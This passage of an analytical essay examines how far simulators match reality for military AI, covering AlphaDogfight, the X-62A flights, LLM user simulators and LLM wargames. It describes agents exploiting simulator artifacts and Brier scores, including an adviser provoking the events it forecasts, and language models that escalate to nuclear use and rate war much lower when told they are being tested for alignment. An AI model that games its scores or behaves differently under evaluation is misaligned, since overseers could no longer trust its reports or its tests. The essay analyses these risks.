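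The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the laboratory also trained its own agents for the teams to practise against. Each new agent fought stored copies of earlier ones and faced the stronger copies more often. Once the new agent won often enough, the program stored a copy of it and made the task slightly harder.

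The simulator modelled flight in detail but the gun very crudely. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the rule. They built the runner-up for Lockheed Martin, which also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. The gun was a cone two degrees wide that extended from the aircraft's nose. An opponent inside the cone, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet, took damage every second at the rate

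$$\frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

The simulation did not model bullets in flight, so an agent did not have to aim ahead of a moving target. Damage built up 20 times as fast at 1,000 feet as at 2,900, which encouraged agents to get close.

A hit from the front also counted as much as one from behind. Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, who then can't shoot back. Heron's agent won largely by turning to face its opponents and shooting, and two of the three policies in Lockheed's agent also learned to attack head-on. When two jets meet head-on at 500 miles per hour each, the distance between them shrinks from 3,000 to 500 feet in about 1.7 seconds. Air Force training rules forbid passing within 500 feet and limit the angles from which pilots can fire the gun. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Heron's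 agent did not have to follow these rules, but they had shaped Banger's habits.

Pope and colleagues list only the opponent's gun and flying below 1,000 feet as ways to lose health in the simulator. If collisions did not reduce health, a very close pass was far safer in the simulator than in the air. That alone does not make the head-on attack an exploit, because a pilot in a real war might also break peacetime training rules to take such a shot.

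The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation fifty times a second. Aviation Today (2020) reported that a co-host of the event, a weapons school graduate, pointed out that nobody has such perfect information in real combat. DeMay and colleagues tried to give the pilot matching information in a virtual-reality headset, but he had to read it from a display while flying.

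Pope and colleagues also found that the same agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. Its networks' outputs differed by about a millionth, probably because the processors rounded numbers differently, and the difference grew with every decision. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places in training. A real aircraft differs from its simulation by much more than a millionth, but that need not lower an agent's average result, because small differences can also turn losses into wins.

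Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the winning agent might have been exploiting the simulator by latching onto "some weird digital artifact" (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020).

### Flying the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. An agent sends it commands as if it were the simulated aircraft, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), agents flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some agents practised dogfighting and others combat beyond visual range.

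The opponents and weapons existed only in software, so these flights mainly tested whether the agents could control a real jet. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without saying how large they were.

Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The flights took place in three test periods, and the engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily (TWZ, *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*), often making changes overnight and flying them the next morning (Flying, *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*).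 The robot arm that picked up bananas improved by practicing on hardware. Twenty-one flights are far too few for an agent to learn that way, so people used them to find faults and then corrected the software or the simulated training.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew at each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI agent during the dogfights.

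The agent did not have to find its opponent, because both aircraft carried pods that exchanged their positions over a data link, as Hefron explained at a briefing in April 2024 (TWZ, *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*). The data contained some noise, unlike the simulator's, but a real enemy would not transmit its position at all. Colonel James Valpiani, who then headed the Air Force's test pilot school, said that even with such good data there were "many deviations, many differences from the simulation environments". He would not say who had won, citing national security. The public therefore has no live score to compare with the simulated 5–0 and cannot calculate a performance gap.

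The most specific public example of a difference between simulation and live flight comes from Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, pilots on early flights found that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately in later tests.

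The AlphaDogfight rules could have encouraged this fault, since they gave more points for close shots and apparently none for avoiding a collision. But Shield AI does not say whether its later training used similar rules, so the connection is a guess. Correcting the fault depended on pilots who knew what a good approach looks like. A program that only compared the jet's recorded motion with the simulator's predictions might have missed the fault, because the simulator could have predicted the approach correctly and still rewarded it.

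The safety rules also kept the live tests away from some of the situations where the simulator's accuracy was most doubtful. Shield AI's limits for stopping a fight included coming within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft or dropping below 10,000 feet. In AlphaDogfight, damage built up fastest when the aircraft were 500 to 1,000 feet apart, and the fight could continue down to an altitude of 1,000 feet. If an agent had learned a trick that worked only in those conditions, the live flights would not have exposed it.

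### Simulated missiles and real infrared data

An Air Force test pilot said in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the X-62A still had no real sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents or contested conditions. The next two projects dealt with different parts of the problem.

In the Have Remy project, students at the test pilot school worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that dodge missiles. Aerospace America interviewed the participants and describes the method.

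1. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simple simulators with domain randomization.
2. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators.
3. In the most detailed one, students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to fly.
4. At least five agents flew the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights. Each trial ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit.

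Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points (individual planned trials). The company's engineers could reproduce an agent's in-flight behaviour in simulation, correct it there and send an update to the aircraft within hours.

Because some of the missiles were impossible to evade, the participants judged the project by whether the agents flew as they had in simulation, and they agreed that the method worked. However, the missiles were still simulated. On one flight, to turn left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which left the crew floating in their seats. This may be a good manoeuvre that pilots had overlooked, or it may exploit an error in the missile model. The flight showed that a real jet can perform the manoeuvre, but not that it would evade a real missile. Testing that would require firing missiles at an unmanned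 target aircraft, or at least comparing the model with records of such firings.

Have Heat replaced the simulated sensor data with live data from an infrared pod on the X-62A. In April 2026, an agent used this data to intercept another aircraft, Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The target was a T-38 trainer, and the agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to a Lockheed Martin release quoted in TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. A success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts. Intercepting a trainer is also easier than dogfighting, where the opponent can turn out of a forward-looking sensor's view.

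The work has since spread beyond this one aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights flown by AI within visual range as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

### What a mock dogfight cannot test

Live flight corrects the simulator wherever something real replaces a simulated part. If the simulated F-16 turns too tightly, recordings from a single flight can show it. The opponent, however, has always been either simulated or cooperative. The opposing F-16 pilot in 2023 made his own decisions, but his aircraft reported its position and both sides kept to safety limits. He had no reason to jam the data link, bring a second aircraft or withdraw. Nobody fired a weapon, so the flights could not correct errors in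 the simulated gun.

Dogfighting is also unusually easy to judge. Valpiani said the programme chose it partly because the Air Force understands it well, including the tactics and "what it looks like to win". Pilots could therefore recognize a bad approach before it caused an accident. Strategists often disagree about whether a finished war was a success, and they can't expect to agree on the value of a single move during it.

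### Instrumented ground exercises

An army can go further and test a whole unit against people trying to beat it. At the US National Training Center, where Corbett set his simulated village fight, a visiting brigade fights a resident force that plays the enemy. Rifles and tank guns carry lasers, sensors on soldiers and vehicles register the hits, and instruments record where units move. Trucks break down and tired officers misread orders, so a plan that ignores such problems can fail there even if it won in a computer wargame.

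The equipment also introduces errors. A laser beam arrives instantly, so a gunner need not aim ahead of a moving truck. A bush that would not stop a bullet can block the beam, so a policy trained on these exercises might learn to hide infantry behind bushes. Artillery shells have no beam, so observers or computers decide whom they hit, much as an umpire does in a wargame. Soldiers know they will survive, and may take risks they would refuse in war. The resident force fights on the same ground month after month and knows it far better than an invader would.

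There are also too few exercises to train a policy or even to compare plans reliably. Suppose one plan truly wins 70 per cent of its battles and another wins 50 per cent. A staff would need about 93 battles with each plan to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. With ten brigades visiting each year and each fighting five comparable battles, this would take nearly four years. Both sides would learn in that time, so the later battles would not be comparable with the earlier ones.

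Exercises are more useful for finding out why a plan fails. The staff can learn from one exercise that a river crossing takes six hours instead of the two the wargame assumed, and correct the game. But they can't learn from any exercise whether an ally will open its ports or an enemy government will give in after losing a battle.

### Fine-tuning strategic advice on real outcomes

To fine-tune strategic advice the way roboticists fine-tune a control policy, governments would have to follow the advice, record the results and adjust the model towards recommendations that turned out well. As with models of political decisions, they would have very few cases to learn from, and each might provide only a single yes-or-no result.

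Reinforcement learning also has to try actions that look worse than the current best, because some turn out to be better. A robot arm can drop a banana as an experiment, but no responsible government would give up a province to improve an adviser's training data, and a defeated government may not survive to use the data. The X-62A had a safety pilot who could switch the agent off, but a country that has followed bad advice into a war often cannot get out of it.

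The results would also come too late. Engineers could correct the X-62A's agents overnight. A navy that orders a new class of submarine today may wait more than ten years for the first one, and may learn whether the choice was right only if a war follows. By then, developers will have replaced the policy that gave the advice many times. Hundreds of other decisions will have affected the outcome, so nobody will know how much of it was due to the submarine.

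Training on historical decisions avoids both the danger and the wait, but the record is missing half of what the training needs. The benefit of choosing plan a over plan b is

$$Y(a) - Y(b)$$

where Y is the outcome that each plan would bring about. A government carries out only one of them, so it never observes both terms. A robot can try one action after the other, but a government cannot rerun a crisis.

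A policy trained on such a record can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a government responded firmly to ten mild crises, eight of which ended well, and made concessions in ten severe crises, four of which ended well. If severity alone determined the outcomes, the choice of response made no difference. But a policy fitted to this record will learn that firmness succeeds twice as often, and will recommend it in the next severe crisis. Separating the effect of the response from that of severity requires cases in which the government responded differently to similar crises, and these are hard to find because governments try not to choose at random. Deterrence is even harder to judge, because when no attack comes, the enemy may never have planned one.

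### Scoring the forecasts behind a recommendation

Some of the claims on which a recommendation rests can be checked within weeks. An adviser who recommends moving troops through an allied port may expect the ally's parliament to approve it this month and the first ship to unload within three days. A staff can ask for a probability for each such event and score it by the Brier score

$$(p - o)^2$$

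Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Exaggerating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse.

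Scoring an adviser's forecasts produces far more feedback than waiting for wars. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, scored thousands of volunteers on several hundred questions about world events. If an adviser gives each of 100 separate events an 80 per cent chance, about 80 should happen, give or take eight. If only 60 do, the adviser is overconfident. Forecasts about the same crisis tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 of them would be weaker evidence.

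Forecasts can directly affect a choice between plans. In the earlier example of three plans, A had the highest expected score if the probability that an ally would close its ports was below about 56 per cent. A staff that puts this probability at 20 per cent expects 79.5 points from A, 67.3 from C and 57.4 from B. If the adviser's forecasts about the ally have been poor, the staff has reason to doubt the 20 per cent estimate, and perhaps to prefer C.

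The plans' scores, however, come from the wargame, so even perfect forecasts about the ports would not show that the game overrates A. To find that out, the staff would have to break the score into claims they can test, such as how fast the port can unload tanks. The government's choice determines whether some claims can be tested. For example, the forecast that a blockading fleet will withdraw if escorts arrive can be scored only if the government sends escorts.

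An adviser trained on Brier scores could also exploit them. It could forecast every morning, with 99 per cent confidence, that no war will start that day, and in most years it would score very well with useless forecasts. Someone else should therefore choose the questions, and compare the adviser's score with that of a simple rule such as predicting that nothing will change. If the adviser's recommendations affect the events it forecasts, it could exploit the scores more subtly. It could predict that the enemy will call up its reserves, recommend a provocative troop movement, and score well when the enemy responds. Using separate systems for forecasts and recommendations, and rewarding only the forecasting system for accuracy, would remove that incentive.

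## Language models standing in for human opponents and users

Human players are too expensive for thousands of training games, so developers can have language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the enemy, the allies and even the umpire. These simulated people are part of the simulator, so their unrealistic behaviour adds to the reality gap, just as a wrong hit rate does. To measure that part of the gap, researchers have to compare people and models in the same role. The best direct measurement so far comes from customer service.

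### Simulated customers and real people

Developers test AI customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The model receives a written task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chats with the agent, which can look up and change records. A program then checks whether the final records match the expected ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and had three of them attempt each of 165 airline and retail tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

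They combined the differences into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four D terms cover style, the amount of information per message, the way customers express doubt or ask questions, and their reactions when something goes wrong. Each is an average over several habits, and the score for one habit is

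$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

where M is how often the model shows the habit and H how often people do. The model GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent, which gives a score of 48. Equal rates would give 100. ECE is the average difference between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of the service match people's ratings.

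The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, with an index of 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Doubts and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate, 100 (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the service | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

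Style accounts for about two-fifths of the difference in the index, and a simulated customer's longer sentences may matter little. Other differences made the agent's work easier. Simulated customers tended to give names and order numbers at once, while people often began with a vague request. When a conversation went badly, people complained, but the models were more likely to politely suggest another approach.

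The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 per cent with the easiest, a gap of about 14 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues had not trained the agent against these simulators, so the gap comes from easier customers, not simulator exploitation. Training against them could widen the gap, because an agent that practised only on customers who always volunteer their order number would have no reason to learn to ask for it.

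Both success rates depend on the benchmark's automatic check, which is unreliable. People judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and that a third of those it marked as successes were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

More capable models did not reliably imitate customers more faithfully. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard poorly predicted how well it imitated them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model, scored 74.7, ahead of GPT-5 with 72.4. Four models specially trained to imitate users or write like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers used their findings to write more realistic instructions for GPT-5-mini. Some of its habits became more human, but its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

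Customer service tests are only indirect evidence of how well models simulate adversaries, because a customer wants the agent to succeed and an enemy wants the adviser's plan to fail. Excessive cooperation makes a simulated customer too easy to serve, but a model told to play an enemy could be either too mild or too aggressive. The customers also had written goals and lost nothing if they didn't get a refund. Zhou and colleagues warn that each new setting needs its own comparison with people. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people for a customer service study, but they can't run the same comparison with heads of government in a nuclear crisis.

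### Crisis games with human players

The first comparisons in wargames used models that are now old. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated simulated conflicts in some form, occasionally as far as using nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) then compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The models also failed to reflect differences between individual players, according to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

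Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with students at US universities who had taken part in four exercises, about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. Each group played a government or an organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a fixed list. The models received the same briefings and lists.

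In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases. In the second, they did so in 16 to 33 per cent. A player choosing at random from the three to six options on each list would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so agreement in the second round was roughly what chance could produce.

Agreement fell partly because the wildfire exercise, where it was highest, lasted only one round, so its 18 decisions are missing from the second. Students are also a doubtful substitute for a government, and the figures are hard to judge without knowing how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. Zhou and colleagues had that baseline for their customers.

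Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. But the models' justifications were mostly about stability, coordination and lower risk, and seldom about how to defeat an opponent.

### Nuclear crises between models

Payne's games produced much more aggressive play. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Every turn, a model had to assess the situation, predict the opponent's move, announce an intention and choose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side responsible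 knew it was an accident.

Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model when counting wins.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

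Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents took advantage. It became far more violent when there was a deadline. The median of its most extreme action per game rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold.

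Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minor gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. Real leaders have made concessions in nuclear crises. In 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

The effect of deadlines is uncertain because the games with and without them used different scenarios, and GPT-5.2's reversal is based on only 12 games. No people played the same game for comparison, so its rules may also have contributed to the violence.

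### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspected in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the game's rules led AI players to escalate. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a border crisis under three set-ups.

1. Both sides set their own goals. They avoided war, although they demonstrated nuclear weapons without using them against each other.
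2. Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red also received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The players then used nuclear weapons.

The objective seems to have caused the escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also described moves in their own words, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so the comparison with his games changes two things at once. Payne attributes the violence to the models themselves. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training text, which they say contains much more about coercion than about backing down.

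League and Dawson propose to separate the effects of the rules by running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario. Some games would give the players a goal and others would let them choose their own. Within each group, some players would pick moves from a list and others would write their own. If the given goal mattered most, the earlier games would have measured their designers' instructions more than the models' inclinations.

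This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to train an adviser. A single sentence about Red's objective may determine whether the adviser practises against an opponent that looks for a way out of the conflict or one that uses nuclear weapons, and a staff usually doesn't know a real enemy's objective.

The models' knowledge of history can also distort their play. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. An adviser tuned on these games could learn to prepare for that invasion and appear to have foresight.

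### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested ChatGPT 4.0 as the Russian player in a wargame against fifteen defence attachés and other senior officers from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The five-turn game began with Russia anchoring a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

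The organizers gave ChatGPT a list of Russian priorities and institutions, each with a numerical weight, and an escalation penalty that averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés recognized this mixture of pressure and deniability as typically Russian.

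Four outside experts on Russia also reviewed the game. They and the attachés found ChatGPT's Russia too rational and orderly. It never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, and it raised the pressure step by step almost regardless of what NATO did. Corruption, delays and false reports from subordinates never interfered with its orders. ChatGPT also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell there.

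Wolfe traces much of this behaviour to the instructions, which rewarded caution through an escalation penalty and did not describe how Vladimir Putin personally takes risks. The organizers ran only one game and had no human team play Russia for comparison, so the evidence for realism is the experts' opinion. Still, this game produced a cautious bureaucracy, while Payne's games, with different models and instructions, produced frequent nuclear attacks.

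### Advice that relies on an opponent's habits

An adviser could learn to exploit any of these habits. Suppose it has to recommend whether NATO should board the platform. If Russia responds in a measured way, boarding is worth 10 points. If Russia responds with a disproportionate attack, NATO loses 100. Leaving the platform alone is worth nothing. With a probability p of a disproportionate response, the expected value of boarding is

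$$10(1 - p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

If the simulated opponent never overreacts, p is zero, boarding earns 10 points in every game, and training will make the adviser bolder. If the real probability is 20 per cent, boarding is worth −12 points on average. Boarding is a bad choice whenever p exceeds about 9 per cent, but the adviser cannot learn this by playing more games against an opponent that never overreacts.

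Payne's games could mislead an adviser in a similar way. An adviser that practised against GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would learn that it can escalate safely, because GPT-5.2 holds back in those games. Near a deadline, the same advice could bring on a nuclear attack. Claude made this mistake without any such training. With a large territorial lead and one turn left before a deadline, it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and then lost. An adviser trained against players that never concede would get no reward for offering the enemy a dignified way to retreat, so it might never learn to do so.

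As with other assumptions in a wargame, training against many different opponents would help only if some of them behave like the real one. Using several language models may add less variety than it seems to. In the exercises that Solopova and colleagues studied, the models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students. Zhou and colleagues accept that agreement among several simulators shows that a result does not depend on one model, but they don't regard it as a replacement for checking with people.

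A simulator can also match average human behaviour without reproducing the differences between individuals. The behavioural parts of the User-Sim Index compare overall rates, so a model could match people's politeness by making every customer polite in 15 per cent of messages, even if some real customers are always polite and others never are. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would not capture how weird people are. In the boarding example, whether the advice is sound depends on the unusual leader who overreacts.

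### Planning with these games or stress-testing with them

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that wargames that use language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Matlin is most worried about open-ended games, where the model's words determine both what a player attempts and what then happens. He lists dangers including opaque adjudication, escalation caused by the umpire's rulings, and a failure of strategic imagination.

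Epstein's experiment with AI umpires supports the concern about adjudication. He examined an exercise in which one published finding rested on only 15 rulings. Each time an AI umpire judged the same moves again, the number of games that produced the finding changed. Staff who read only the exercise's conclusions would not have known how fragile this one was. Vidra and colleagues similarly warn that the quality score and wargame check in their own benchmark for military plans may reward features that an expert reviewer would reject.

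Panda and Reddie object to replacing people in wargames at all. They call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because a wargame is a way to study how people think under strategic conditions. They think games between models can reveal something about language models but little about how people would fight.

There are still good reasons to run the games. They are cheap to repeat, and Lamparth and colleagues expect this to tempt governments to try them. League and Dawson add that AI systems will probably take part in real decisions, so a game without them would leave out part of the decision-making. Matlin also supports one use of the games, stress-testing AI systems that may influence decisions.

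A simulation needs less realism for stress-testing than for planning. If an adviser recommends a nuclear strike in a simulated border dispute, its developers have reason to investigate even if no real enemy would behave like the simulated one. Sensible advice in 1,000 such games shows only that those games did not provoke a failure. Some alarms will be false because absurd scenarios can provoke absurd answers, but people can examine them one by one.

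The NATO game showed how a stress test can also help human planners. ChatGPT invented a legal basis for Russia's presence near the platform, and the attachés disagreed about how to answer it. The Latvian attaché noticed during play that the legal claim was wrong, because the maritime safety treaty ChatGPT cited does not provide for the zone it had declared. The game still exposed a possible disagreement among allies, who could prepare a joint answer to such claims without assuming that Russia would make this one. If they had instead used the game to estimate how Russia would respond to a boarding, the advice would have depended directly on ChatGPT's unrealistic restraint.

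### Advisers that take the situation for a test

A walking robot's policy receives joint angles and speeds, and usually nothing that indicates a test. A language model reads its instructions and may respond to signs that it is in an exercise, so its advice could differ between a wargame and a real crisis even if the game represented the crisis perfectly.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured how telling models they are being tested affects their willingness to start a war. He asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate that willingness from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Every model rated each scenario ten times as it stood and ten times with an added opening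 sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 ratings.

The sentence lowered the average rating for willingness to start a war by 13.4 points, from 20.7 to 7.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). The rating fell for all 20 models. It fell most for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from an average of 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which factors mattered, so a staff could not correct for it just by adding 13 points back to every answer. The next table shows how much a high value of each factor moved the rating, in standard deviations of the ratings under the same condition.

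| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| High probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| High domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Many civilian deaths | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Many military deaths | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| High economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Suppose one war will probably succeed but kill many civilians, while another, otherwise identical, will probably fail but kill few. The average model prefers the first war by 0.33 standard deviations (1.14 − 0.81) without the sentence, but slightly prefers the second, by 0.09 (0.88 − 0.79), with it. A test that announced its purpose could therefore mislead a staff about which option the adviser would favour in ordinary use.

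The change came mainly from the models giving less weight to success and public support. They also gave less weight to military deaths and economic cost, and the small increase for civilian deaths could be due to chance, so the models did not give more weight to the costs of war in general.

The experiment does not prove that the models were hiding their real preferences, because the added sentence mentions human values as well as a test, and a model might treat it as a request to give those values more weight. Chupilkin notes that his design cannot separate the two effects. Running one version that mentioned only a test and another that mentioned only human values could separate them. The original prompt was also plainly hypothetical, so the higher ratings may not match what the models would advise in a real crisis.

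Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in 2026 that models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real after testers had told them they were in a simulation. An adviser tuned on thousands of wargames might similarly treat a real warning of attack as another exercise.

Domain randomization does not solve this problem if every version of the game still looks like a game. Chupilkin recommends testing models with and without obvious signs of evaluation, and checking how they weigh the facts as well as their final answers. A staff could go further and make its exercises look exactly like real crises, with the same message formats and incomplete reports. But if it falsely told the adviser in every exercise that the crisis was real, the adviser would have good reason to doubt that message when it was true.
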